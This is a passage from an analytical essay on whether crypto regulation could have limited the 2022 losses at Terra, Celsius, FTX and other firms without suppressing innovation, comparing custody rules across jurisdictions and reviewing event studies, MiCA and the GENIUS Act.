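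Critics called the SEC's approach regulation by enforcement, meaning an agency tells an industry what the law requires by suing companies instead of writing a rule first. The law firm Seward & Kissel complained that Gensler had not explained how to tell which tokens were securities. Liftik (2024), a securities lawyer, told Congress that the SEC had let the public down.

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted on these actions, made the fullest case from inside the agency. In her January 2023 speech, *Remarks before the Digital Assets at Duke Conference*, she said that the SEC invited people to describe their projects and then sent them "home with a court date". She calculated that, at its current pace, the agency would need about 400 years to deal with every token it considered a security. With nearly 10,000 tokens, that is roughly 25 a year. A rule would have covered them all as soon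 as it took effect. She suspected that the SEC avoided writing one because it would have had to admit that it probably needed more power from Congress, which might have given the job to another agency.

### BlockFi

The SEC's settlement with BlockFi on 14 February 2022 supports both sides. BlockFi borrowed tokens from ordinary customers, paid them interest, and lent the tokens to large trading firms. According to the SEC's *BlockFi Agrees to Pay $100 Million in Penalties* (2022), these interest-paying accounts were securities that BlockFi had sold without registration since March 2019. The SEC also found that BlockFi had misled customers for more than two years about the risk of its loans. Without admitting or denying the findings, BlockFi agreed to pay $50 million to the SEC and $50 million to 32 states, and stopped offering the accounts to Americans.

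In *Statement on Settlement with BlockFi Lending LLC*, Peirce (2022) dissented but conceded that many securities lawyers had expected the case. She objected to what BlockFi had to do next. It had to register a new product, which usually takes months and would probably take longer for crypto. It also had 60 days to show that it no longer counted as an investment company. It could not register as one, because registered investment companies may not issue the kind of debt that BlockFi's accounts represented. Its remaining option was an exclusion that firms rarely used and the SEC had little experience with. She called such a process "labyrinthine" and feared that ordinary customers would lose the product. BlockFi never completed the registration and went bankrupt that November, soon after FTX.

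Gensler and Peirce therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a company can know that its product is probably illegal without knowing any legal way to sell it. Companies that only wanted to sell tokens did have a legal way. In 2019 the start-up Blockstack got clearance for a public sale under a lighter procedure, after ten months and about $2 million in costs. Exchanges and lenders had a much harder time. In December 2020 the SEC offered temporary relief to brokers that would hold tokens for customers, on condition that they did not also deal in ordinary securities. Two years later, Peirce said, no firm had used it. Her account of registration fits the evidence better for businesses that held customers' money, which were the ones that failed in 2022.

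Gensler's claim that the law was clear also looks too strong in hindsight. In July 2023 two federal judges in Manhattan disagreed about whether the Howey test treats tokens bought on an exchange differently from tokens bought directly from the issuer. *FinTech Regulation in the United States* (Jill Grennan, 2026) adds that American agencies failed to coordinate and that developers adjusted their products to fail the Howey test. Vague regulatory boundaries encourage this kind of circumventive innovation, as narrow ones do.

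None of this excuses the worst conduct. A firm that doubted whether its tokens were securities had no reason to think it could mislead customers about its loans or spend their deposits. Firms could also have kept customers' assets separate from their own without a rule requiring it. *5 Lessons the Crypto Industry must learn from the FTX Disaster* (Tapscott, 2022) calls for regulating companies that hold other people's assets, although Tapscott has worked in crypto since 2015 and wants regulation by enforcement to end.

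### Who gained from slow enforcement

Late enforcement rewarded firms that did not ask for permission. Suppose an unregistered product earns a lender $40 million a year and the SEC takes three years to act. After a $100 million penalty, the lender still keeps $20 million, while a rival that waited for approval has earned nothing. BlockFi sold its accounts for almost three years and held about $10 billion of customers' assets in them by late 2021. Its penalty was about 1 per cent of those assets. Coinbase told the SEC about its plans for a similar product and dropped it in September 2021 after the agency threatened to sue, while BlockFi went on selling its accounts for another five months.

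Harper (2024), in *Regulatory Uncertainty Pushes Good People Out of Crypto*, relays venture capitalist Chris Dixon's argument that able founders chose other industries because the rules for crypto were unclear. Harper suggests that better competitors might have crowded out FTX or exposed it sooner. Good providers leave a lemons market in a similar way, but Harper offers no data and accepts that there is "no direct line" from unclear rules to FTX. Dixon's firm invests in crypto companies and would gain from friendlier rules.

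### The version of premise 1 that survives

The word "effective" in Premise 1 can make the premise true by definition. If a rule counts as effective only when no disaster follows, then any disaster means the rules were ineffective. A fairer test is whether a firm had a duty to keep customers' assets separate from its own, and whether an official with the power to inspect the firm was checking before it failed.

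New York and Japan had such a duty and licensed firms that officials could inspect. American federal law mostly fails the test. As Peirce explained, the SEC can routinely examine only firms that register with it, and the large exchanges and lenders had not registered as securities businesses. The SEC could sue them for not registering, but it did not regularly inspect their books. This was true whether the firms ignored a clear law or could not find a way to comply. The Bahamas had a law and a registered firm, but there is no public sign that anyone checked the firm effectively before November 2022.

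Premise 1 is true if it means that most of the crypto market grew without anyone effectively checking that it followed the rules. If it means that no law applied, it holds only for ordinary trading in bitcoin and similar tokens under American federal law. This limits what the collapses can prove, because FTX failed under a recent law designed specifically for crypto. The useful comparison for premise 3 is between the rules that FTX and the lenders faced and stricter rules enforced in time.

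## The crypto losses of 2022, and whether rules would have limited them

The total market value of crypto tokens fell from $2.9 trillion in November 2021 to $1 trillion in June 2022 (Gorton and Zhang, 2024, *Bank Runs During Crypto Winter*). Such figures exaggerate the harm, because market value can fall by more than buyers lose. Suppose a project has issued a million tokens, most buyers paid $1 each, and the latest sale was at $10. The tokens' market value is then $10 million. If the price falls back to $1, the market value drops by $9 million, but most buyers have lost none of the money they paid.

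Two kinds of real loss matter for premises 2 and 3: some people bought a token whose price fell, and others left money or tokens with a company that could not return them. Rules on reserves, lending and custody can limit the second kind but do little about the first.

### What small investors lost

The best-known estimate of losses from falling prices comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) used data on downloads of more than 200 exchange apps in 95 countries. They could not see what people bought, so they assumed that each new user bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month after. On this assumption, the median user had spent $900 by December 2022 and lost $431 of it, and more than four fifths of users had lost money. Almost three quarters had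 downloaded an app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000.

The result depends heavily on the end date. Bitcoin cost about $17,000 in December 2022 and passed $100,000 two years later, when the median user's remaining $469 of bitcoin would have been worth about $2,800. People who held their own bitcoin could wait for the price to recover, but customers of a bankrupt company could not. Many smaller tokens never recovered.

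The BIS economists also found that after both the Terra and FTX collapses, holdings in wallets with more than 1,000 bitcoins fell while holdings in wallets with less than one rose. They conclude that large investors probably sold to small ones before prices fell further. But exchanges keep many customers' coins in very large wallets, so frightened customers moving their coins to their own wallets would have produced the same pattern.

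Losses at failed companies are easier to document. The Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023) counts about 4.3 million customers owed money by five bankrupt platforms, including 1.9 million at FTX and 540,000 at Celsius, though some people had accounts at more than one platform. This is enough to establish premise 2. Whether known rules would have limited the harm depends on how each company failed.

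### Terra: a stablecoin without dollars

Terraform Labs ran a digital ledger called Terra, which had a token called Luna. Terra's stablecoin, TerraUSD, had no dollars behind it. Instead, the ledger's software let anyone swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of new Luna, or the reverse. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for Luna, sell the Luna for a dollar, and keep 2 cents before fees. The software destroyed the swapped TerraUSD, and the smaller supply helped push the price back up.

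The cheaper Luna became, the more of it the software had to create. By May 2022 there were about 18.5 billion TerraUSD.

| Price of Luna | New Luna for one TerraUSD | New Luna if holders swapped all 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.0125 | 231 million |
| $1 | 1 | 18.5 billion |
| $0.001 | 1,000 | 18.5 trillion |

Creating more Luna does not have to lower its price, because each swap of TerraUSD for new Luna also cancels a claim on Luna's value. Investors who understood this would already have allowed for that claim in the price they paid for Luna. But Liu, Makarov and Schoar report in *Anatomy of a Run* that discussions on social media mostly treated Luna's price as separate from the amount of TerraUSD.

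How much TerraUSD holders recover depends on how investors value Luna after the swap. Suppose all Luna together is worth *M*, there are *S* TerraUSD, and every holder swaps at once. The holders then own a share *S*/(*M* + *S*) of all Luna. If investors recognise that the debt has gone, the total value of Luna rises to *M* + *S* and holders get a full dollar per TerraUSD. If investors still value all Luna at *M* despite the new tokens, holders get only *M*/(*M* + *S*) dollars per TerraUSD. That is 80 cents when Luna is worth four times as much as the outstanding TerraUSD, and 50 cents when the two are equal. Holders who expect the lower payout will try to get out before everyone else.

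TerraUSD grew mainly because of Anchor, a lending program on Terra that paid depositors about 19.5 per cent a year. Similar programs paid 2 to 3 per cent on other stablecoins in early 2022. Anchor's borrowers never paid enough to cover this, and at times more than half of its loans went to people who deposited the borrowed money straight back into Anchor. Terraform and a foundation connected to it made up the difference, partly by swapping Luna for new TerraUSD. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day.

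On 7 May two large holders withdrew around 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor, and others followed. Terraform and the foundation spent about $2.5 billion, mostly in bitcoin, to support the price, but this was less than 14 cents for each TerraUSD. On the evening of 9 May the total value of Luna fell to that of TerraUSD. TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents, and was below 20 cents by the end of 13 May. In the last three days the supply of Luna rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion. The swap also became more expensive as more people used it, which kept many depositors from escaping that way. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) likewise attributes the failure to a combination of design flaws.

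Everyone could watch the withdrawals on the public ledger, but this did not protect small investors. Liu and colleagues found that holders with more than 10 million TerraUSD in Anchor lost 26 per cent on average, while those with less than 1,000 lost 76 per cent. The smallest depositors, on average, kept adding money until 10 May.

The rule that fits this failure is a full-reserve requirement, under which an issuer must hold a dollar in safe assets for every token. Since 2009, EU law had already required issuers of electronic money to protect the funds they received and redeem the money at face value. Under a full-reserve rule, Terraform would have needed $18.5 billion in cash or safe bonds, so it could not have issued TerraUSD on nearly that scale. The rule would have suppressed this kind of stablecoin rather than made it safer.

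Even full reserves do not guarantee a stable price. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents because its issuer had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The price recovered within days, after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits. A reserve rule also would not have protected people who bought Luna as an investment. It would have helped only if someone had enforced it against Terraform, which operated from Singapore and South Korea and sold its tokens worldwide.

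### Celsius: long loans and instant withdrawals

Celsius, like BlockFi, paid customers interest on their tokens, which it lent or invested. Customers could withdraw at any time, but Celsius could not always get the tokens back quickly. Gorton and Zhang call such companies "crypto banks" because, like ordinary banks, they borrowed short-term and lent long-term.

A business like this can suffer a run, in which customers withdraw because they expect others to do the same. Suppose a lender owes its customers $100 but has assets worth only $90. If customers who are owed $60 withdraw all of it, only $30 is left to cover the remaining $40 of claims, and the other customers get 75 cents on the dollar. Every customer therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others. A run can even ruin a lender that has enough assets to repay everyone, if it has to sell them quickly for less than they are worth.

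Celsius did not have enough assets to cover what it owed. Pillay (2023), the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found that between 2018 and June 2022 Celsius promised customers $1.36 billion more in interest than it earned from their deposits. It set its rates to beat competitors and took greater risks to earn more. By June 2021, about a third of its loans to institutions had no collateral. Its founder, Alex Mashinsky, told customers that it did not make unsecured loans. Celsius also spent at least $558 million buying its own token, CEL, which pushed up the price while Mashinsky was selling at least $68.7 million of his own.

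Celsius customers withdrew about a fifth of their money in the twelve days from 9 May, after Terra started to fail. By 27 May the company had enough liquid assets to cover only 30 per cent of the bitcoin it owed. When it failed its own test for surviving a run, it made the test easier. It stopped withdrawals on 12 June and filed for bankruptcy a month later, reporting that its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.2 billion, according to The Block's *Celsius failed to report $800 million in losses*.

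Banking law has a rule for most of these problems. Banks must have capital to absorb losses, keep enough liquid assets to survive heavy withdrawals, and limit how much they lend to one borrower. The lending limit would have mattered at several companies that lent to Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund that failed in June 2022. Under international standards, a bank may generally lend one borrower no more than 25 per cent of the bank's core capital. A bank whose core capital equals a tenth of its assets can therefore lend at most 2.5 per cent of its assets to any one borrower. In the Chicago Fed's figures, the lender Voyager Digital had lent Three Arrows about $680 million, or 21 per cent of what Voyager owed customers just before the June run.

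Gorton and Zhang want to add deposit insurance, which made American bank runs much rarer after 1934. Insurance would have removed customers' reason to run, but the insurer would have had to cover the money that Celsius had already lost. It can also encourage lenders to gamble, because insured customers stop caring what a lender does with their money, so Gorton and Zhang would combine it with close supervision.

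Segregation of customer assets would have been the wrong rule for Celsius, because a business that borrows tokens in order to lend them cannot keep them all set aside. From March 2020 its terms of use said that customers who deposited tokens gave up ownership of them, even while Mashinsky was telling customers that the coins were still theirs. Even Japan's custody rules let an exchange borrow tokens from its customers, provided it makes clear that this is not safekeeping and keeps the debt manageable. Banking rules would have made Celsius safer, but it would also have paid much lower interest and attracted far fewer customers.

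### FTX: customers' money at a sister firm

An exchange can avoid this risk by segregating all its customers' assets. The customers can then all withdraw their full holdings on the same day.

FTX told customers that their assets were their own, but it let Alameda Research use them. At first FTX had no bank account, so customers sent dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX recorded the deposits in its own ledger while Alameda held the money. FTX's software also let Alameda borrow up to $65 billion and exempted it from the automatic sales that other traders faced when their bets lost money. When Alameda's lenders asked for repayment in mid-2022, Alameda used FTX customers' money to repay them.

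On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Four days later the head of the rival exchange Binance said he would sell his company's FTT. FTX's customers withdrew $7.8 billion between 6 and 11 November, more than a third of what it owed them. Bankman-Fried said FTX had kept enough liquid assets to cover 24 days of average withdrawals, which turned out to be only 80 per cent of what customers withdrew on the worst day. The main exchange stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy three days later, about $8 billion short. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

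A segregation rule addresses exactly this failure. It does not stop an owner from stealing, but it makes any transfer of customers' money to the owner's trading firm a breach that an auditor or inspector can look for. FTX's own subsidiaries make it easier to judge how well this works in practice.

### Six units of the same company

FTX had units in several countries under different rules, but they all had the same owner and lost public confidence in the same week. Comparing them is therefore about as close to an experiment on the effects of regulation as crypto offers.

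| Unit | Main rules on customers' assets | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | Segregation, annual audit, 95% of tokens offline | Withdrawals reopened on 21 February 2023 |
| LedgerX, United States | Segregation, supervised by the CFTC | Stayed open, outside the bankruptcy |
| FTX EU, Cyprus | Segregation of clients' cash | Claims for cash opened in March 2023, but many customers waited until 2025 |
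| FTX Australia | A licence for derivatives, which did not cover safekeeping of tokens | In administration from 11 November 2022 |
| FTX US | Mainly state money-transmission licences | Withdrawals stopped on 11 November 2022; repayment through the bankruptcy from 2025 |
| FTX Digital Markets, Bahamas | Registration under the DARE Act, with custody rules in a separate act | Liquidation; repayment from 2025 |

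Japan had tightened its rules after thieves took about $530 million of tokens from the exchange Coincheck in 2018. From 2020, exchanges had to keep at least 95 per cent of customers' tokens in cold wallets, whose keys are kept offline. They could keep the other 5 per cent online for daily withdrawals, but had to hold the same amount of their own tokens offline as cover. Every exchange also reported quarterly on whether it kept customers' assets separate from its own, and an outside accountant checked this at least once a year.

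Cuervo's study for the International Monetary Fund, *Technical Note on Regulation and Supervision of Fintech* (2024), describes how this worked when FTX failed. FTX Japan had kept customers' cash in a trust account and their tokens in cold wallets. On 10 November, a day before the group filed for bankruptcy, Japanese officials ordered FTX Japan to keep its assets in the country. Four days later it announced that it had more than enough cash to repay its users. But its computer systems depended on its parent company's, and for several weeks it was unclear whether American bankruptcy law had frozen the assets, so customers waited fifteen weeks for their money.

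Customers of FTX's Japanese unit were still the first FTX customers to get access to their money after the collapse, according to Bloomberg's *FTX unit in Japan becomes first to resume customer withdrawals* (2023). At about the same time, on 8 February 2023, the court-appointed liquidators of FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian unit, were only presenting their initial findings, in their *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023).

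LedgerX, which FTX bought in 2021, did even better. It ran an exchange for crypto derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a token. On 1 December 2022 the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told a Senate committee that LedgerX was "healthy", "solvent" and "operational", and had been "walled off" from the rest of the group (*Rostin Behnam points to CFTC-regulated LedgerX as success story amid FTX collapse*). FTX's administrators sold it as a working business in 2023.

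FTX US is a useful comparison because both companies operated in the same country. No federal agency inspected how FTX US looked after its customers' tokens. It kept processing withdrawals for three days longer than the main exchange, but the group's new management later found that FTX US had less crypto in its wallets than it owed.

### Which rule made the difference

FTX Japan and LedgerX both had to segregate all customers' assets, and each had a supervisor who regularly checked that it did. FTX EU had to segregate cash, but its customers still waited a long time, so segregation works best when the local company can also make payments without its parent. A licence alone was not enough, since all six units had some kind of licence or registration. Offline storage was not decisive either, because LedgerX survived without Japan's 95 per cent requirement.

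Offline storage protected customers from a different danger, theft, because thieves can reach tokens much more easily in an online wallet than in an offline one. On the night of FTX's bankruptcy filing, somebody stole more than $400 million in tokens from its main exchange and FTX US.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the rules at random, and the two units that did best were established businesses that FTX had bought, with their own staff and procedures. FTX had owned the Japanese company for less than a year. FTX Japan also had only about 17.8 billion yen (roughly $130 million) in cash and deposits, less than 2 per cent of the shortfall at the main exchange, and a larger unit might have tempted Bankman-Fried more.

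Who controls the keys may also matter more than where a company stores them, since a cold wallet's safety depends on the people who can authorise transfers. A commenter in *Block11 Lessons from FTX Collapse and New Capital Risk Framework*, an online discussion of a talk by a Japanese official, argued that Japanese staff needed full control of the backup key and of the software that approves transfers, or people at FTX's headquarters might have been able to empty the wallets. The comment doesn't show that headquarters actually had the key. But a theft in February 2025 supports the general point. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a cold wallet at the exchange Bybit by tricking its staff into approving a transfer.

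Japan's regulator changed its guidelines after FTX collapsed. Exchanges that belong to international groups must now be able to repay customers even if their foreign systems stop working, and must warn customers that a foreign bankruptcy court might claim customers' assets. The regulator has also urged other countries to match its oversight. One of its officials blamed the scandal on "loose governance, lax internal controls and the absence of regulation and supervision", according to Axios' *How Japan handles crypto exchanges differently*.

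### Fraud was already illegal

Critics of new rules point out that FTX's owner was already breaking the law. Mashinsky and Terraform's co-founder Do Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud. Someone willing to risk decades in prison for fraud is unlikely to be deterred by a penalty for poor record-keeping.

This is a good argument against relying on penalties but a much weaker one against inspection. Fraud law usually applies after the money has gone, while an inspector can find a shortfall when it is still small. FTX Japan and FTX US had the same controlling owner, and FTX US and LedgerX were subject to the same fraud law, so neither the owner's character nor fraud law can explain why their customers fared so differently.

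Inspectors can miss fraud too. The American broker Peregrine Financial was subject to the CFTC's segregation rules, but its founder stole about $215 million from customers over nearly twenty years by forging bank statements. The fraud came to light in 2012, when the industry's supervisory body started getting account balances directly from the banks. MF Global, another broker under the same rules, was missing $1.6 billion from its customer accounts when it collapsed in 2011, although the customers eventually got everything back. How well a segregation rule protects customers therefore depends on how well someone checks that the assets are there.

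Behnam made a stronger claim to the Senate committee, that a bill giving the CFTC power over ordinary crypto trading would have prevented FTX's collapse by banning conflicts of interest (Basar 2022, *Behnam Says DCCPA Would Have Prevented FTX Collapse*). The bill might well have protected customers of FTX US. But most of the missing money was at FTX.com, which did not serve Americans, so the bill probably would not have reached that exchange. The bill would also have given Behnam's agency new powers, and Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it.

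### Failures among licensed firms

Some failed companies had licences or belonged to groups that did. The crypto lender Genesis had a sister company with a New York BitLicense, but the licence covered the sister company's trading business, not Genesis's lending. Genesis had borrowed tokens from about 340,000 customers of the exchange Gemini and lent $2.4 billion to Three Arrows. It stopped withdrawals in November 2022. Its failure is better evidence that rules can miss the risky part of a group than that lending rules don't work.

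Signature Bank is a harder case, because it was a fully regulated bank in New York. The Chicago Fed reports that FTX's failure put severe pressure on Signature and on Silvergate, another bank that served crypto companies. In March 2023 Silvergate decided to close, and the authorities seized Signature four days later. Crypto companies held large deposits at both banks and could withdraw them at any moment, and most of Signature's deposits were above the insurance limit. Neither bank had invested its depositors' money in tokens.

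Bank rules limited the harm to customers from these failures, though they did not prevent them. Silvergate repaid its depositors in full. Signature's depositors could use their money on the next working day because the government decided to protect even uninsured deposits, which cost the deposit insurance fund more than $2 billion. Celsius's customers waited about eighteen months for their first payments and did not recover everything. For premise 3, what happened to customers is a better test than whether the company survived, but the comparison has to include what the rescue cost others.

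An opposing view is that the runs did a regulator's job by shutting down companies that had taken foolish risks. The Chicago Fed mentions this argument but calls it "small solace" to customers whose money was trapped. Market discipline also came late and hurt those least able to judge the risk. At Celsius, as at Terra, holders of large accounts withdrew fastest, and those with more than $1 million made 35 per cent of the withdrawals in the final run.

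### Repayment at old prices

Most FTX customers eventually got more dollars than they were owed in November 2022. Under the plan the court approved in October 2024, customers with claims of up to $50,000 were due about 119 per cent of the value of their accounts on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Payments began in February 2025. Bankman-Fried's defenders cite the repayments as evidence that FTX was short of cash, not insolvent.

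An FTX customer who held dollars got all of them back with interest, more than two years late. A customer who held one bitcoin had a claim for $16,871 and received about $20,000. By then a bitcoin cost about $96,000, so the customer got about a fifth of what they would have had if FTX had kept the coin. FTX Japan's customers could withdraw the bitcoin itself and benefit from the later rise in its price.

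The repayment also depended on luck. FTX and Alameda had made investments that later rose sharply in value, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic that cost $500 million and sold for about $1.3 billion. If those investments had failed, customers would have borne the loss. Despite the gains, customers had been secretly exposed to a risk they did not accept.

### Code without an operator

Custody rules only work when a company holds the assets. In decentralised finance (DeFi), people lend and trade through programs on a public ledger, and sometimes nobody can stop a program or reverse a payment. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that hackers stole $3.8 billion in crypto in 2022, more than four fifths of it from DeFi.

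In April 2022, an attacker stole from the stablecoin project Beanstalk, whose token holders could vote on what to do with its funds. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to get a controlling share of the votes, and voted to send the funds to himself. The project lost about $180 million. Segregating customers' assets from a company's own would not have helped, because no company held the assets and the program did exactly what its rules allowed. Requiring an independent review of the code might prevent some thefts, but officials would have trouble finding someone to penalise when anonymous programmers skip the review.

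Many projects that call themselves decentralised do have an operator, though. Terra let token holders vote on changes to its software, and Anchor had a separate token for voting on its interest rates. But 26 addresses accounted for 90 per cent of the Luna swapped for TerraUSD, and Liu and colleagues found that Terraform controlled almost all of them. A reserve rule could have applied to Terraform as the issuer. Lawmakers can therefore regulate some of DeFi by identifying who controls a program in practice, but this would not have helped Beanstalk's users.

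### Keeping banks out of crypto

The crypto crash did little damage to the wider economy. Cornelli and colleagues compared countries and found at most a weak link between crypto app use and falls in share prices or tighter financial conditions in the week after the Terra and FTX collapses. App use is a crude measure of exposure, since a bank can own crypto in a country where few people use the apps. Still, there was no general financial crisis like the one in 2008.

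Supporters of containment, which means keeping crypto apart from ordinary finance, credit regulators with keeping banks' losses small in the crash by never letting them own much crypto. Japan bars banks and insurers from buying crypto as an investment, whether directly or through funds and derivatives. American bank regulators discouraged banks from dealing in crypto, and from March 2022 an SEC accounting rule made holding it for customers expensive.

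Gorton and Zhang offer a different explanation. Crypto lenders mostly lent to other crypto companies, which used the money to trade tokens with each other. Few ordinary businesses had reason to borrow bitcoin, so few depended on companies like Celsius for loans. If this is right, the damage would have stayed within crypto even under looser banking rules, at least in 2022. It is hard to test one explanation against the other because both predict the same result. Under either one, the next crash could do more harm, because crypto companies have since built closer links with banks and other businesses.

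Containment protects people who never bought crypto, but it did not protect the customers of Celsius or FTX. It may also have concentrated withdrawals at Silvergate and Signature, where crypto companies kept much of their cash because most other banks avoided them. When crypto customers needed their money back, those two banks faced heavy withdrawals.

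## What crypto rules cost in innovation

Premise 4 is that rules strict enough to limit these losses would not have suppressed innovation of comparable value. Nobody has measured the lost innovation directly. The nearest evidence comes from event studies, which compare a market just before and just after an announcement. If new rules drive business away, trading should fall in the country that announces them.

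### Trading after new rules

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, applied this test to dozens of government actions in six major jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. The actions ranged from new licences for exchanges to fraud cases and court rulings. Using detailed records of bitcoin and ether trading on 56 exchanges, the two legal scholars estimated how much trading a country's exchanges would normally have had, then checked whether the amount after each announcement was unusually high or low.

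*The Dog that Didn't Bark*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports hundreds of versions of a test for capital flight, which found almost no sign of it. Traders did not noticeably leave countries that tightened their rules or move to welcoming ones. Capital flight should be easier to find in crypto than in most industries, the post points out, because a trader can easily switch to a foreign exchange.

But an effect can exist without being detectable. *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) describes estimates for 23 American actions, some so imprecise that trading could have stopped completely or more than doubled. Crypto trading swings so much from week to week that a rule could drive away a tenth of a country's traders without a detectable drop. Feinstein and Werbach accept that null results support only limited conclusions, but their advice that governments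 not treat capital flight as a main concern is more confident than their data allow.

Trading volume is also a poor measure of innovation, because people can keep trading bitcoin in a country where nobody dares to launch anything new. The exceptions Feinstein and Werbach mention bear more directly on innovation than their main results do. Worries about American securities law led many coin offerings to register in other countries, and exchanges that served Americans sometimes declined to list new tokens.

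### Why prices moved when trading did not

Auer and Claessens (2018), in *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, a study for the BIS, found that regulation moved crypto markets considerably. They tracked the price of bitcoin around 151 Reuters reports about regulation from January 2015 to June 2018. Over a 24-hour window, the price rose 1.5 per cent on average around favourable news and fell 3.1 per cent around unfavourable news. News of bans or that securities law might apply lowered prices the most. General warnings to the public had no effect, and news of a legal framework written specially for crypto raised prices.

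Prices can change even when trading volume does not, because a price reflects expectations about the future. If investors think a rule will keep a tenth of future customers from buying a token, they will pay less for it today, even though every current trader is still trading. Bad news can also increase trading for a while, as investors who want to get out sell.

This explains only part of the conflict, because Auer and Claessens also found that bad regulatory news reduced the number of transactions and active users. They measured activity on public ledgers, whereas most exchange trades appear only in the exchanges' own records. They also combined the news into an index that gave the most weight to the kinds of news that had moved bitcoin's price most, which makes an effect easier to detect.

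A study of the days around a regulatory announcement could miss a gradual decline in trading. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations* examined six markets that accounted for 99 per cent of world trading. Local rules affected the bitcoin price only briefly but discouraged local trading in the longer term, especially in countries whose financial markets were less open.

More recent price data are less clear. Farzulla (2026), in *Sentiment Without Structure*, studied four tokens between 2019 and 2025. After seven lawsuits, bans and similar actions, prices averaged 11 per cent below expectations, but the plausible range ran from a 31 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. Eight pieces of good regulatory news, such as the approval of bitcoin funds, were followed by an average fall of 14 per cent, but half of them came within a month of unrelated bad news. With so few events and such overlap,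 the sample is too small and messy to overturn the earlier result.

Even a clear rise in token prices would not prove that a rule helped innovation, because a token's price reflects what its owners hope to gain. A rule that let exchanges gamble with deposits might also raise prices. Auer and Claessens think investors welcomed special crypto frameworks because they expected milder treatment than under securities law.

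### Companies and programmers

At least ten companies, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New York when the deadline to apply for the state's crypto licence, the BitLicense, passed in August 2015. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the full cost of applying at about $100,000. By January 2017 the state had granted only three BitLicenses, although a few firms had obtained banking charters instead.

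Most of this was displacement. Kraken and Bitfinex stopped serving New Yorkers but continued to grow elsewhere. Companies that wrote software without holding customers' money generally did not need the licence, and some well-known ones, such as Consensys and Chainalysis, were based in New York City. The burden fell most heavily on small firms that wanted to hold customers' assets. In 2020 New York responded with a conditional licence that lets a newcomer operate in partnership with a licensed firm.

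The share of crypto developers who live in the United States also fell, from 38 per cent in 2015 to 19 per cent in 2024, according to Electric Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto. The number living there still rose several times over, because the worldwide total grew more than tenfold. India gained more new crypto developers than any other country in 2024, although its government taxes crypto gains at 30 per cent and its central bank has long been hostile to crypto. People in the industry often blame American regulators for the falling American share, but India's supply of programmers was growing quickly in every field, which probably explains more of the shift than crypto law does.

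Grennan's data on financial technology start-ups from 2012 to 2024 are also evidence against a general exodus. The United States still had a high density of start-ups in almost every branch of the field, and an exceptionally high concentration of those combining AI with crypto. But she thinks legal uncertainty threatens innovation, and the data cannot show how many more companies would have started under clearer rules.

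Japan has both strict custody rules and a large crypto market. By early 2025 its exchanges had more than 12 million customer accounts, about one for every ten people, though some people have several. The accounts held over 5 trillion yen, or roughly $33 billion. But Japan has produced few globally important crypto projects. For years an industry body had to vet each new token before an exchange could offer it, which often took months. Several founders moved to Singapore, mainly because Japan taxed companies on the rising value of tokens they had issued but not sold. The government relaxed that tax in 2023. The tax was not regulation in the sense used here, so its effects are weak evidence of how much innovation custody rules prevent.

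### Europe's single licence

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) lets a company licensed in one member state operate in all of them. In return, the company must keep customers' assets separate from its own, among other duties. The stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024 and most of the others that December, but existing firms could continue under national law until as late as July 2026.

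By July 2025, regulators had licensed about 40 crypto service providers and 14 stablecoin issuers, and more followed. Well over a thousand firms had registered under the older national rules. The difference overstates the decline in active firms, because many of the registered companies did little or no business and some firms were still using the transition period.

The biggest departure was Tether, whose dollar stablecoin USDT is the largest in the world. Tether did not seek authorisation, and exchanges withdrew USDT from European customers. Coinbase removed it in December 2024, and Binance ended ordinary USDT trading for them in March 2025. Tether also discontinued its euro stablecoin.

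Tether objected to MiCA's requirement that large issuers keep at least 60 per cent of their reserves in bank deposits, which it considered less safe than government debt. The objection served Tether's interests, but it had some merit, since USDC lost its dollar peg in 2023 because some of its reserves were deposited at a bank that failed. The reserve rule is partly a design standard. A performance standard would require issuers to be able to repay every holder on demand but give them more choice about how to do so.

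The amount of USDT in circulation still rose from roughly $140 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $180 billion a year later, so Europe's rules did not suppress the product worldwide. Within Europe they redirected customers to authorised competitors such as USDC. There is also some sign that the rules encouraged new products, since nine European banks, including ING and UniCredit, announced plans in September 2025 to issue a joint euro stablecoin under MiCA. The announcement does not show that people will use the coin, and euro stablecoins made up well under 1 per cent of the world market at the time.

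### The American stablecoin law

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. It requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every token, so a stablecoin like TerraUSD could not qualify. It also bans issuers from paying interest to holders.

Stablecoins did not grow faster after the Act became law, though supporters cite their growth as evidence that clear rules help a technology spread. The total in circulation rose from about $205 billion at the start of 2025 to $260 billion when the Act became law, or about 3.7 per cent a month. It then rose to a little over $300 billion by the end of the year, or about 3 per cent a month. Investors may have acted early because they expected the bill to pass, in which case the law caused part of the earlier growth.

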